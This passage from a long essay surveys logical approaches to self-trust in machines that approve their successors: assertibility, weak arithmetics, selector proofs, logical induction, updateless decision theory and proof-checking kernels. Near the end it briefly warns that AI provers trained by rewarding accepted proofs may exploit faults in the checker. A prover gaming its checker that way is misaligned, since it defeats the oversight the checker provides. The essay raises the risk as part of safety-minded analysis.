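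This is the ordinary argument for a system's soundness with "assertible" in place of "true". M can carry out this version itself, because □ applies to sentences that contain □. The same reasoning shows that the consistency of S□ is assertible. Like S, S□ proves that, for every n, it has a proof of "n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1". The endorsement makes each of these sentences assertible, and axiom 4 combines them into the single assertible sentence that no n is the number of a proof of 0 = 1.

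None of this conflicts with Löb's theorem, because the endorsement always adds a box. Applied to the sentence □A, it gives "if Prov(□A) then □□A", while Löb's theorem is about "if Prov(□A) then □A". Getting from the first to the second would mean removing a box, which requires release. Weaver even leaves out of S□ the rule that infers A once □A is proved. If a proof of A used that rule k times, the endorsement would only yield A with k + 1 boxes in front.

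A second theorem limits what S□ can prove. If S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, S□ does not prove A, □A, □□A, or A with any larger number of boxes. The proof defines which sentences fail at each of a series of stages. False equations fail at every stage. No sentence of the form □B fails at stage 0, and at each later stage □B fails if B failed at the stage before. An implication fails at a stage if, at that stage or an earlier one, its second half failed and its first half did not. So A fails at stage 0, □A at stage 1, and □□A at stage 2. Weaver checks that no axiom of S□ ever fails and that modus ponens never leads from sentences that don't fail to one that does.

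The stages also make it easy to see why capture can stay when release and excluded middle have to go:

- "If 0 = 1 then □(0 = 1)" never fails, because 0 = 1 has already failed by the time □(0 = 1) does.
- "If □(0 = 1) then 0 = 1" fails at stage 0, where only its second half fails.
- "□(0 = 1) or not □(0 = 1)" fails at stage 1, because by then both halves have failed.

M cannot prove this second theorem for its own system without assuming that S is sound. It is a reassurance for the designers.

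### Letting M act on assertible sentences

Weaver proposes that if M may take an action given a sentence A, it should also be allowed to take that action given □A. He calls this the box rule. Together with the endorsement, it resolves all four of M's difficulties.

| Difficulty | What M has proved | What follows in S□ |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's report, or a proof too long to write out | Prov(A0) | □A0 |
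| A general statement | For every n, Prov(A(n)) | □A(n) for every n, and so □(for every n, A(n)) |
| A combined sentence | A0 or Prov(A0) | A0 or □A0, then □A0 by capture |

The second row depends on axiom 4, and therefore on the idea that infinitely many arguments can be combined into one. This idea allows M to act on a general statement that may have no finite proof. It is defensible if S is sound, because the second theorem then rules out □A for any false sentence A of arithmetic, but it is still a substantive assumption about what counts as a good reason.

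The box rule is also safer than telling M to ignore every "Prov" in a sentence, which can turn a true sentence into a false one. In S□, M cannot delete "Prov" from both halves of an implication, because the rule allows inference from Prov to □ but not back, and "if □A then □B" does not yield □(A → B).

Successors that act on their own pose a harder problem, since M has to approve in advance whatever a successor may do. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to avoid the problem by having the new machine only prove theorems while M takes all the actions. For a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean putting some parts of the code off limits.

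If the successor must act, Weaver relaxes the condition each machine must meet before acting. M may take an action once it has proved that, if it does so, the goal is achieved, with k₁ boxes in front of "the goal is achieved". Its successor must prove the same of its own action with k₂ boxes, the next machine with k₃, and so on. Axioms state that k₁ = k₂ + 1, k₂ = k₃ + 1, and so on without end. Suppose M knows that the successor will act, and only on a proof that its action achieves the goal with k₂ boxes. By the endorsement, whatever the successor proves is assertible, which adds one box and gives the k₁ boxes that M's condition requires, so M may switch the successor on. Every machine in the chain can use the same system.

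No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all those equations, because a sequence that keeps falling by 1 eventually reaches 0. If k₁ were 100, the chain would end after a hundred successors. But any finite number of the equations can hold together, and a proof uses only finitely many, so no contradiction follows. Weaver suggests thinking of k₁ as some unspecified very large number. He admits that the solution is nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it, has a standard one. M's result is also rather weak, because nothing in S□ removes the boxes.

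### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Löb's theorem can cause the same trouble in the formal logics of knowledge and belief that philosophers and game theorists use. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) traces the trouble to four conditions: the agent can consider self-referential sentences, can apply modus ponens to what it knows, knows every theorem of the logic, and has positive introspection, meaning that it knows that it knows whatever it knows. If a logic meets all four and also has the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every sentence. S5, the most popular logic of knowledge, has this problem. The standard logic of belief fails similarly because it requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent.

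Ahrenbach proposes two logics that drop positive introspection for knowledge and belief. They must also drop negative introspection (knowing that one does not know something), because it would restore positive introspection. They keep the principles that knowledge is true and that beliefs are consistent. In the first logic, an agent believes A only if its beliefs are consistent with its knowing A. The second, weaker logic requires only that what the agent knows be consistent with its knowing A.

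Weaver instead gives up the principle that whatever is assertible is true. He keeps positive introspection for assertibility, "if □A then □□A", which follows from Capture. Ahrenbach keeps the truth principle for knowledge because the whole philosophical tradition holds that one can only know truths. That seems right about knowledge, but a weaker notion such as assertibility may not require truth.

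There is also a problem with Ahrenbach's solution. Let U be the sentence "the agent does not know U".

1. If the agent knows U, then U. (knowledge is true)
2. If the agent knows U, then the agent does not know U. (from 1, by what U states)
3. The agent does not know U. (from 2)
4. U. (from 3, by what U states)
5. The agent knows U. (from 4, since the agent knows every theorem)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, and no line uses positive introspection. Logicians call this argument the knower paradox. Ahrenbach shows by counterexample that Löb's theorem is not derivable in the new logics, but the counterexamples contain no sentence like U. Ahrenbach thinks a logic for human-like agents should include such sentences, but adding them makes both logics inconsistent. The argument doesn't affect the belief half alone, because beliefs can be false, so line 1 fails for them.

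Dropping positive introspection would not help M. The corresponding condition for formal provability is P3, which M's designers cannot leave out because S proves it.

### Arithmetic without multiplication

Dan Willard, a logician and computer scientist, spent more than 25 years on systems that contain a statement of their own consistency. In *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, Willard (2018) explains that the statement is easy to write. We add the sentence "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms together with this very sentence" to a list of axioms, using the same kind of self-reference as in J. Willard stresses that adding this sentence usually makes the system inconsistent. This happens if the system contains ordinary arithmetic, so he weakens the arithmetic.

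His systems avoid it by not assuming that any two numbers have a product, which most people would not think of as an assumption. They can still define multiplication in terms of division. For instance, 6 × 7 = 42 holds because 42 divided by 6 is 7, while 41 divided by 6, rounded down, is less than 7. But they cannot prove that for all x and y there is a z with x × y = z. Most of their basic operations, such as subtraction, division and taking logarithms, never produce a number larger than their inputs.

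This matters because proofs have Gödel numbers, and long proofs have very large ones. If we start with 2 and keep squaring, the number of binary digits roughly doubles each time, but if we keep adding the number to itself, it gains only one digit each time. Proving that very large numbers exist is therefore much harder in a system that can add but not always multiply.

The other ingredient is a restricted kind of proof called a semantic tableau. To prove A, we start from "not A" and draw out consequences in a branching tree until every branch contains a contradiction. Tableaux lack the rule of modus ponens, which in an ordinary system combines proofs of B and of B → A into a proof of A hardly longer than the two together. A tableau proof of A also exists, but it may be vastly longer, and a system without multiplication may be unable to prove that it exists. Gödel's argument fails here because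 it requires the system to prove that provability respects modus ponens (the condition P2).

Willard's systems with addition can consistently assert that they are consistent under tableau proofs. Others give up even the principle that every number has a successor, and can assert their consistency under ordinary proofs with modus ponens. These systems can't be strengthened much. Results by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others show that no natural system that proves every number has a successor can verify its own consistency under ordinary proofs. A system that also has multiplication cannot do so even under tableau proofs. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) reaches a similar goal for sets by a different construction.

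The systems are still stronger than one might expect. Willard starts with any list of axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic, whose theorems of the form "every number passes a certain finite check" are all true. He then constructs a consistent system that proves all those theorems, with minor changes of notation, and asserts its own consistency under tableau proofs. The system can also prove that products exist for all numbers below any fixed bound. Willard argues that practical problems do not require short proofs that there are numbers with more digits than the universe has atoms.

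He acknowledges that the system lacks multiplication, that tableau proofs are inefficient, and that the consistency statement is an axiom. He can remove some of the inefficiency by allowing "B or not B" as a starting point for sentences B that a finite search could settle. Allowing it for every B would in effect restore modus ponens and make the system inconsistent. He defends the axiom by saying that he wanted a system that can assume its own consistency without becoming inconsistent, and did not set out to prove consistency in the most demanding sense.

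An argument from M's consistency axiom to M's consistency would be premise-circular. The evidence for M's consistency is Willard's theorem, which he proves outside the system in stronger mathematics. The axiom is also too weak to take M from Prov(A0) to A0, since it only lets M conclude that "not A0" has no proof.

### Consistency one derivation at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov keeps multiplication and modus ponens but questions what "consistent" means. He first made the proposal in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) and gave the main technical account in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024). In his view, David Hilbert, who wanted to secure mathematics by proving it consistent, treated consistency as an infinite series of statements C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) is the statement "n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1". To prove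 the series, we need a selector, which is a procedure that produces a proof of C(n) for any given n, and a single finite proof that the selector always works.

For example, we can extend Peano arithmetic by adding the statement that it is consistent, then adding the statement that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on forever. Let T be the theory with all these axioms. Any proof in T uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some stage of the construction, and T has an axiom stating that this stage is consistent. The proof therefore does not end in 0 = 1. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked what is wrong with this argument as a proof in T that T is consistent. Artemov answered that it is a correct selector proof, even though T does not prove the single sentence "for every n, C(n)".

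For Peano arithmetic he uses partial definitions of truth. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each level of complexity, some formula defines truth for sentences up to that level. Given a proof, the selector finds a level high enough for all its lines and shows that every line is true under that level's definition. Since 0 = 1 is not true under that definition, the proof does not end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can verify that this procedure succeeds for every proof. It can therefore combine its separate proofs that each finite list of its axioms is consistent, though not into the single consistency sentence that, by Gödel's theorem, it cannot prove.

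In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, Artemov (2025) argues that the single sentence normally used to express consistency is stronger than consistency itself. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers", and in some of these structures one such number counts as a proof of 0 = 1. No finite text corresponds to that number, so Artemov thinks it is irrelevant to consistency. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) concludes that formal systems can certify their own consistency and that this removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI.

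The obvious objection is that people wanted a general assurance that covers the proofs nobody has seen yet. If we already have a proof, we can check whether it ends in 0 = 1 by reading the last line. Peano arithmetic proves here that "for every n, this procedure yields a proof of C(n)", but we need the soundness scheme to conclude that "for every n, C(n)". M was in the same position earlier, when it had proved that S proves every instance of a general statement but could not conclude the general statement. Artemov accepts this gap but counts what Peano arithmetic proves here as a proof of consistency.

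*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) shows that the formal result guarantees little by itself. M's two-case proof that S has a proof of every C(n) already describes a selector. When n is the number of a proof of 0 = 1, the selector derives C(n) from that contradiction. Any system with a modest amount of arithmetic can verify that this selector always succeeds, whether or not the system is consistent.

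Artemov excludes such selectors by first requiring an informal mathematical argument for consistency. He uses the formal version only to certify that this argument needs no axioms from outside the system. He adds that the usual view also relies on informal judgement, because someone has to decide which arithmetical sentence really expresses consistency. That is a fair reply about definitions, but the case for consistency then depends entirely on the informal argument, which assumes induction for sentences of every complexity. Anyone who accepts that much can also see that "for every n, C(n)" is true. Readers who doubt Peano arithmetic will doubt the argument too, so in Dummett's terms it explains but does not persuade.

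Selector proofs are still useful to logicians. Grobner extends the construction to set theory, and thinks it matters because it reveals a level of proof between the separate instances and the single sentence, not because it challenges Gödel. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed an upper limit on the method, which is that Peano arithmetic has no selector proof of consistency for any system that includes both Peano arithmetic and the sentence stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, finds that Peano arithmetic does have selector proofs of consistency for infinitely many sound systems that are stronger than Peano arithmetic but below this limit.

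The practical gain for M is small. Artemov and Tyko Strassen proved in 1992 that, for each particular text t, Peano arithmetic proves "if t is a proof of A, then A". If t is a proof of A, then A is a theorem, and if it isn't, a calculation shows that the "if" part is false. Either way, the statement follows. M can therefore rely on any proof it has, but it still can't act when it knows only that some proof exists, which was the difficulty with the assistant.

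### An unsound system that endorses itself

Weaver's endorsement theorem does not assume that S is sound, and he gives an example that shows what this means. Let S be Peano arithmetic together with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". S is consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot refute that axiom. Now build S□ as before. It proves that all its own theorems are assertible, by the same steps as a system with true axioms, and it also proves:

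1. 0 = 1 has a proof in Peano arithmetic. (the false axiom)
2. Prov(0 = 1). (from 1, since S□ contains Peano arithmetic)
3. If Prov(0 = 1) then □(0 = 1). (the endorsement)
4. □(0 = 1). (from 2 and 3)

With the box rule, this lets M install any sorting program, including one that deletes the list. S□ proves "if 0 = 1 then A0" for any A0, and capture makes that implication assertible. Axiom 5 then gives □A0.

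Without the box rule, the same false axiom might have done no harm. Suppose A0 is "the new program puts every list in the right order within a stated number of steps", so that a finite calculation can check any one list. If A0 were false, some list would fail the check and Peano arithmetic would prove that it fails, so any system that contains Peano arithmetic and proved A0 would be inconsistent. Since S is consistent, it never proves a false sentence of this kind, and M would install only programs that work. Consistency is enough for such licences, but the box rule, which lets M act on its assistant's reports, requires more of S.

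The rival proposals don't help detect the false axiom either. S proves each finite part of itself consistent, as every extension of Peano arithmetic in the same language does, so it has a selector proof of its own consistency. But it also proves the arithmetical sentence stating that it is inconsistent. Adding Willard's axiom to a system usually makes the system inconsistent, so finding the axiom in an unfamiliar system is, if anything, a reason to doubt that system's consistency.

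Self-endorsement gives a doubter no evidence that a system is sound, because an unsound system can prove the same endorsement. The best defense of self-endorsement is that it lets M use trust the designers already have. They trust S, or they would not let M act on its theorems, and they would accept each of M's proofs if they saw it. Without an endorsement, M cannot use that trust when its assistant reports a proof. Weaver's second theorem shows that the designers must be right about the soundness of S, which they can investigate from outside the system. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, makes the related point that people could hardly motivate themselves to think without at least tentatively presuming that their thinking is consistent.

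The reply works for designers who have good independent grounds for trusting S, and the endorsement can help them a little. If □(0 = 1) appears among M's theorems, the second theorem implies that S is unsound. In Weaver's example it appears after four lines, whereas a search for 0 = 1 would never succeed. But a designer who knew what to look for could have found Prov(0 = 1) among S's theorems without using □, and a false axiom about the computer that runs the sorting program need not lead to any such theorem.

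## Self-trust based on probability and track record instead of proof

M's designers believe that S is sound, but neither they nor M needs to be certain of it. Suppose M's licence lets it install the new sorting program once it assigns A0 a probability of at least 0.99. Suppose also that M assigns A0 a probability of 0.999 given that A0 has a proof in S. When the assistant reports a proof of A0, M can then act on the report without fetching the proof.

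M can handle the combined sentence "A0 or Prov(A0)" just as easily. If M is sure of it, A0 can be false only if S has proved a falsehood, and M gives that a probability of at most 0.1 per cent. M's trust need not decline over a long chain of successors either. If the only doubt concerns S, which they all use, M's confidence in the whole chain stays at 99.9 per cent. It would fall to about 90 per cent over a hundred generations if each added its own independent risk of 0.1 per cent.

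Löb's theorem limits what S can prove, but M can still assign probability 0.999 to "if Prov(A0) then A0" without proving it. M needs a reason for that probability, though. To trust its own later probabilities as well, M must be able to reason about them without contradiction.

### Where Löb's argument breaks down

Replace "A has a proof" with "M assigns A at least 0.9". The counterpart of Löb's theorem would be that S proves A whenever it proves "if M assigns A at least 0.9, then A". Armstrong observed in 2013 that this fails, as Demski and colleagues recount. A counterexample needs only two modest assumptions: S can prove that M is nearly certain of any given theorem of S, and that M's probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Then S proves:

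1. 0 ≠ 1. (theorem of arithmetic)
2. M assigns "0 ≠ 1" more than 0.9. (from 1)
3. M assigns "0 = 1" less than 0.1. (from 2)
4. If M assigns "0 = 1" at least 0.9, then 0 = 1. (from 3, since the "if" part is false)

S can prove line 4 and still be consistent. If the argument used Prov instead of M's probabilities, it would stop at line 2, because S cannot conclude from its proof of "0 ≠ 1" that "0 = 1" has no proof.

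Löb's derivation fails because M has only approximate information about its own probabilities. If M assigns A a probability of at least 0.9, it can assign probability 1 only to the claim that A's probability is at least 0.899, or some other figure below 0.9. The self-referring sentence J is now "if M assigns J at least 0.9, then A", but the derivation yields only "if M assigns J at least 0.901, then A". The difference between the two thresholds can be as small as we like but never zero, so J doesn't follow.

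### Probabilities that refer to themselves

The sentence H, "M assigns H a probability less than 0.3", shows why M has to tolerate this small uncertainty. If M had exact access to its own probabilities, it could determine whether H is true and would have to assign it 1 or 0. But H is false if M assigns it 1 and true if M assigns it 0, so either assignment would be wrong.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round this. They add a symbol P for the reasoner's own probabilities and require, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

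If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

M may then assign H a probability of exactly 0.3. M is certain that its probability for H lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it assigns only 0.3 to the claim that this probability is below 0.3. A fixed-point theorem shows that some assignment of probabilities meets the requirement for all sentences at once.

The work came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth. Tarski's theorem rules out a predicate that agrees exactly with the truth, but P only approximates the actual probabilities, though to any desired precision.

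The announcement *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* says that this result does not yet solve the problem of machines that approve successors. That would take a version a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. One commenter on the announcement objected that nobody had shown the probabilities to be definable in the language, and that without this the reflection principle has little force. The objection has some merit, because the fixed-point theorem proves that a suitable P exists but doesn't show how to compute it.

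### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines probabilities that a program can compute, so arithmetic can describe them. The paper models a reasoner as a market in sentences. A share in a sentence A pays $1 if A is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for A on that day. A theorem prover slowly publishes theorems, while traders, which are also programs, bet based on the prices. For example, if shares in "A" and "not A" sell for 40 cents each, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and eventually collect $1, even without any information about what A means.

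The market is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Setting the prices is circular, because each day's prices and trades depend on each other. For example, if traders could buy the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 80 cents" at any price below 80 cents and sell it at any other, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a stable price exists if each trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so the circle is harmless. Under this requirement, the price of the example sentence converges to 80 cents.

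The market also acquires a track record. For an endless list of sentences that the theorem prover can eventually prove or disprove, if the difference between their average price and the proportion that are true converges, it converges to zero. The same holds for any part of the list that an efficient rule can pick out. This is stronger than calibration, which requires only that sentences priced at 80 cents be true 80 per cent of the time. A forecaster can fake calibration by assigning 80 per cent to a few things it knows to be true, but an efficient rule could pick those out.

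### Deferring to a later estimate

The self-trust theorem concerns what the market expects today about its own later prices. For each day n, fix a later day f(n), a sentence Aₙ, a threshold pₙ and a small width wₙ > 0, all of which efficient programs can work out (pₙ may also depend continuously on the prices so far). Let Tₙ be 0 if the price of Aₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, and 1 if that price is above pₙ + wₙ, with a straight-line rise in between. Write Eₙ for the market's expectation on day n, and count Aₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

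Eₙ(Aₙ × Tₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(Tₙ) − eₙ,

where the error eₙ shrinks to zero as n grows.

Suppose A is the sentence "the new program sorts this list correctly within a billion steps", and the market has had no time to run the program. The market assigns a probability of 0.5 to its price for A being 0.9 next month, and 0.5 to it being 0.3. By another theorem, the market's current price is about equal to the average of its possible future prices, weighted by the probabilities it assigns them, so today's price for A is about 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

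With a threshold of 0.8 and a width of 0.05, T is 1 if the later price is 0.9 and 0 if it is 0.3, so T's expected value is 0.5. By the self-trust theorem, the market gives at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the combination "A is true and the later price is high". Dividing by 0.5 shows that today's price for A, conditional on the later price being above the threshold, is at least 0.8, up to the small error. A related theorem gives the exact figure, 0.9.

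This does for probabilities roughly what the soundness scheme would do for proofs, since the market defers to reasoning it hasn't yet carried out. But it makes an exception for some sentences about the market's own future prices. Let K be "the market's price for K on the later day will be below 0.5". If that price is 0.5 or more, K is false, so the market should not defer to it. The theorem would be false for such sentences if it used a sharp cut-off instead of the gradual T.

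Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, say that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic learns to assign high probability to there being no contradiction among proofs up to any length a program can specify, however fast that length grows from day to day. Yet its probability for the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never approaches 1, because its theorem prover never rules out infinitely large "numbers" that count as proofs of 0 = 1.

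A contributor to the reference page *Löb's theorem* recalls that the obstacle to self-trust was a major focus at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016 and became much less important after logical induction. That seems fair as a judgement about theory, but logical induction offers little for a working machine, because its guarantees hold only in the long run and no program can compute how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use.

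### Agents that leave their later decisions alone

M needs to make decisions as well as predictions. Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by probability, would want to change how it will decide later. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would face.

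In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. If a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, then every policy that involves rewriting its own code has an equally good alternative that behaves the same way without rewriting. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every action in advance, so the agent has no later decision-maker to trust.

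In the other version, the agent makes one choice at a time and can fall into traps. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably pressed red the first time, it presses red again. It would have done better to rewrite itself beforehand. One theorem assumes that no such traps exist, and Demski and colleagues admit that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. This is close to a premise-circular argument for self-trust.

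Their main theorem gives the agent more to reason about. It assumes that:

- a self-modification fixes one later response and cannot force further modifications;
- making the modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then giving that response anyway;
- the agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, though it may not know what the rule will select;
- the later choice that looks best by itself is also the best one to combine with its present choice;
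- the agent expects at least as much from "whatever my rule selects" as from the best particular combination of choices.

Committing in advance to a later response can't be worth more than committing to the best one. By the last three assumptions, the agent expects to do at least that well by leaving the choice open, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent.

The argument relies heavily on the last assumption, which Demski and colleagues call rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent also needs expectations about its own expectations. The framework of Christiano and his co-authors could provide these consistently, but no computer could run it. Replacing it with logical induction creates a new problem. An inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so there is little reason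 to honour the commitments it would have made at the start. Demski and colleagues propose ways to deal with this, but only as conjectures, and they describe even their theorems as mathematical sketches.

### Testing soundness against the world

The essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* questions whether an agent should look for a proof of soundness. Whether a logic is sound depends on what its symbols refer to, and the rules for manipulating symbols don't determine that. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason flawlessly from its rules and still be wrong about the game. The essay proposes that an agent should hold its belief in soundness outside its logic, with less than certainty, and test it. If the belief fails a test, the agent can change its logic, change what the symbols refer to, or limit the situations in which it relies on the logic. Until the belief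 fails a test, the agent can accept another agent's proofs on the same grounds as its own.

A commenter objected that, as with S+, the agent could trust agents that use S but not agents that share its extra belief that S is sound, including its own future self. The essay's author answered that M needs to rely only on the assistant's proofs in S, whatever else the assistant believes. The commenter replied that restricting the assistant to S deliberately weakens its reasoning, so M can still approve only weaker successors. The commenter also doubted that an agent could check what its symbols refer to when they concern the external world or uncomputable facts about numbers.

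The author thought that whether a subordinate will act on its proofs in an approved way was a separate problem, but the commenter thought that overcoming the obstacle meant being able to delegate such actions. Much later, the commenter conceded that they had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle to arise, but still did not claim to understand the proposal.

The essay's answer works for an assistant that only proves theorems, but the designers had already dealt with that case by rewriting M's licence. The essay gives no design for a successor that acts. More usefully, it suggests that experience can count against a belief in soundness, as it would for the chess program the first time an opponent castles.

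### What a good record assumes

The figure of 0.999 could also come from a record of successful tests. Suppose the designers check a thousand of M's conclusions by independent means and find no mistakes. If they began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, the probability that the next conclusion is true is 1001/1002, or about 0.999.

This calculation depends on the starting assumption, or prior. Suppose someone begins with equal confidence in the hypothesis that M never errs and the hypothesis that M errs on every proof longer than a million lines. If all thousand proofs were shorter than that, the record fits both hypotheses equally well, so this person is still only 50 per cent confident that M's first proof of two million lines is correct. The designers' calculation also assumes that the next conclusion is similar to the earlier ones. M could argue that past records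 have usually been a good guide to later performance, but that argument is rule-circular.

Logical induction offers a partial defense of this approach. Its theorems hold whatever the market's early prices were, and they don't assume that the future resembles the past. They guarantee only that no efficient trader can exploit the market without limit. Prices come to reflect any pattern in the sentences that an efficient trader could exploit, and where there is no such pattern, a rival reasoner with similar resources would have nothing to exploit either. This guarantee rests on a mathematical proof that doesn't use the market's own success as a premise. But we still use ordinary logic to follow the proof, and a bad prior can do harm for longer than anyone can calculate.

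Defenders can add, as Yudkowsky does for induction, that a reasoner has to use its existing methods to examine those methods. Checking a track record can at least reveal that a machine is unreliable, unlike the machine's own proof of its soundness. For example, a machine that is wrong one time in ten has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing fifty independent checks.

The checks must be independent of the machine. In a logical inductor, the theorem prover settles the bets, and the self-trust theorem requires the prover's axioms to be consistent but not necessarily true. Suppose the prover uses Weaver's example of an unsound system, Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The market then has an excellent record by the prover's standards and keeps deferring to its later prices, even though its price for the false axiom rises towards a dollar.

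## Proofs checked by a program separate from the prover

If M outputs its proofs, its designers can use a separate program to check each of its conclusions independently. This program can be much simpler than M, because checking a finished proof is easier than finding one. The checker reads only the proof, so it doesn't matter whether M found it by systematic search, by luck or with help from a language model.

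### What a kernel does

Designers of proof software have kept proof checking separate from proof search for over fifty years. N. G. de Bruijn's Automath, from the late 1960s, stored every proof in full so that a short program could check it. In the 1970s Robin Milner and his colleagues built LCF, which had a function for each rule of inference. The programming language ensured that only these functions could create an object of the type "theorem". Users could add thousands of lines of search code, and a mistake in that code might make a search fail, but it could not produce a theorem that the rules did not allow.

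The protected part is the kernel. HOL Light, a prover that John Harrison wrote in this tradition, has a kernel of about 400 lines. Lean's kernel is larger but still small compared with the rest of Lean. As *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains, people usually write Lean proofs with tactics, commands that transform the current goal until nothing remains to prove. The tactics build a complete proof, which the kernel checks without relying on the tactics.

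Like Martin-Löf's theories, Lean treats statements as types and proofs as their members. To check a proof, Lean's kernel computes its type and compares that type with the statement.

Take the statement A → ((A → B) → B), which is modus ponens written as a single implication. One proof of it is the term `fun a f => f a`. This is a function that takes a proof a of A and a proof f of A → B, and applies f to a. Slightly simplified, the kernel does the following:

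1. It records that a has type A and that f has type A → B.
2. It reaches "f a" and looks up f, which expects something of type A and returns something of type B.
3. It looks up a, finds that its type is A, and compares this with what f expects. The two match, so "f a" has type B.
4. It puts the two inputs back in front, which gives the whole term the type A → ((A → B) → B).
5. It compares this type with the statement. They are the same, so it accepts the proof.

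If someone tries to prove modus morons by applying f to a proof b of B, the kernel rejects the term at step 3 because b has type B and f requires an argument of type A.

The kernel also has to calculate. In Lean, "12 is even" means that some number k satisfies 12 = k + k. A proof supplies the number 6 and a standard term for "anything equals itself". The kernel adds 6 and 6, gets 12, and accepts. If someone submits the same proof for "13 is even", the kernel again gets 12 and rejects it. Long calculations are slow in the kernel, so Lean lets users run them as compiled code outside it, which is somewhat less safe.

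The kernel applies modus ponens at step 3 without a justification for the rule, but the person deciding whether M may install the sorting program was worried about M, not about modus ponens.

### Why the prover's reliability no longer matters

If the kernel accepts only genuine proofs in S, and S is sound, then A0 is true whenever the kernel accepts a proof of it. This argument assumes nothing about M, so it holds even if M is error-prone or even deceptive. Reid's comparison to asking a man whether he is honest no longer applies, because the argument does not rely on M's honesty.

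The argument works only if the kernel is right about every text that anyone could submit. If the kernel has a fault that the prover can find, the prover's reliability still matters. A good record with proofs that mathematicians wrote in good faith is weaker evidence than it looks, because those proofs may never trigger the kernel's faults. A powerful prover that searches for anything the kernel will accept may well find them. The risk is especially high with AI systems trained by rewarding accepted proofs, since a text that exploits a fault earns the same reward as a real proof.

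A separate checker also covers only the proofs that M can write out, so it does not help when M has established that a proof exists but the proof is too long for any machine to produce. The checker can confirm that A0 follows from the axioms, but not that the formal sentence A0 means what the designers intended.

### Proving that a checker is correct

The doubter can now ask why anyone should trust the checker. The answer is that the program implements the rules of S correctly and that those rules never lead to a falsehood. If S is consistent, Gödel's second theorem implies that S can't prove the second claim, but it doesn't rule out a proof in S of the first, which is about the text of a program.

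Harrison (2006), in *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light*, addressed both parts. HOL Light's logic has an axiom of infinity, which supplies an infinite collection of objects. Harrison proved in HOL Light that the logic without this axiom is sound. He then added an axiom that supplies a far larger collection and used this stronger system to prove that the ordinary logic, including infinity, is sound. In both cases he used a stronger system to prove a weaker one sound, as M can do for a successor that uses a weaker system.

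Harrison verified a detailed model of the kernel, written in HOL Light's own language. The program that people run is written in OCaml instead, and the model left out the rules for introducing definitions. Users of HOL Light therefore still must trust that the model matches the program, that the OCaml compiler translates the program correctly, and that the computer works. They must also trust the kernel that checked Harrison's proofs, the same one he was verifying. He still thought the results removed most practical worries.

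Jared Davis's 2009 dissertation describes Milawa, which he designed to extend itself. It starts with a simple checker that accepts only tiny steps. Proofs in such steps become enormous, so users want a checker that accepts bigger steps. Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the current one must accept a proof that anything the new checker accepts can also be proved in tiny steps. Davis repeated this in several stages.

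Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because each stage proves only "if the new checker accepts A, then Prov(A)". The step from Prov(A) to treating A as proved is in Milawa's program, not in its logic. M's designers took the same step when they rewrote its licence to accept Prov(A0). If the original system is sound, the new checker adds no theorems and only allows shorter proofs of existing ones.

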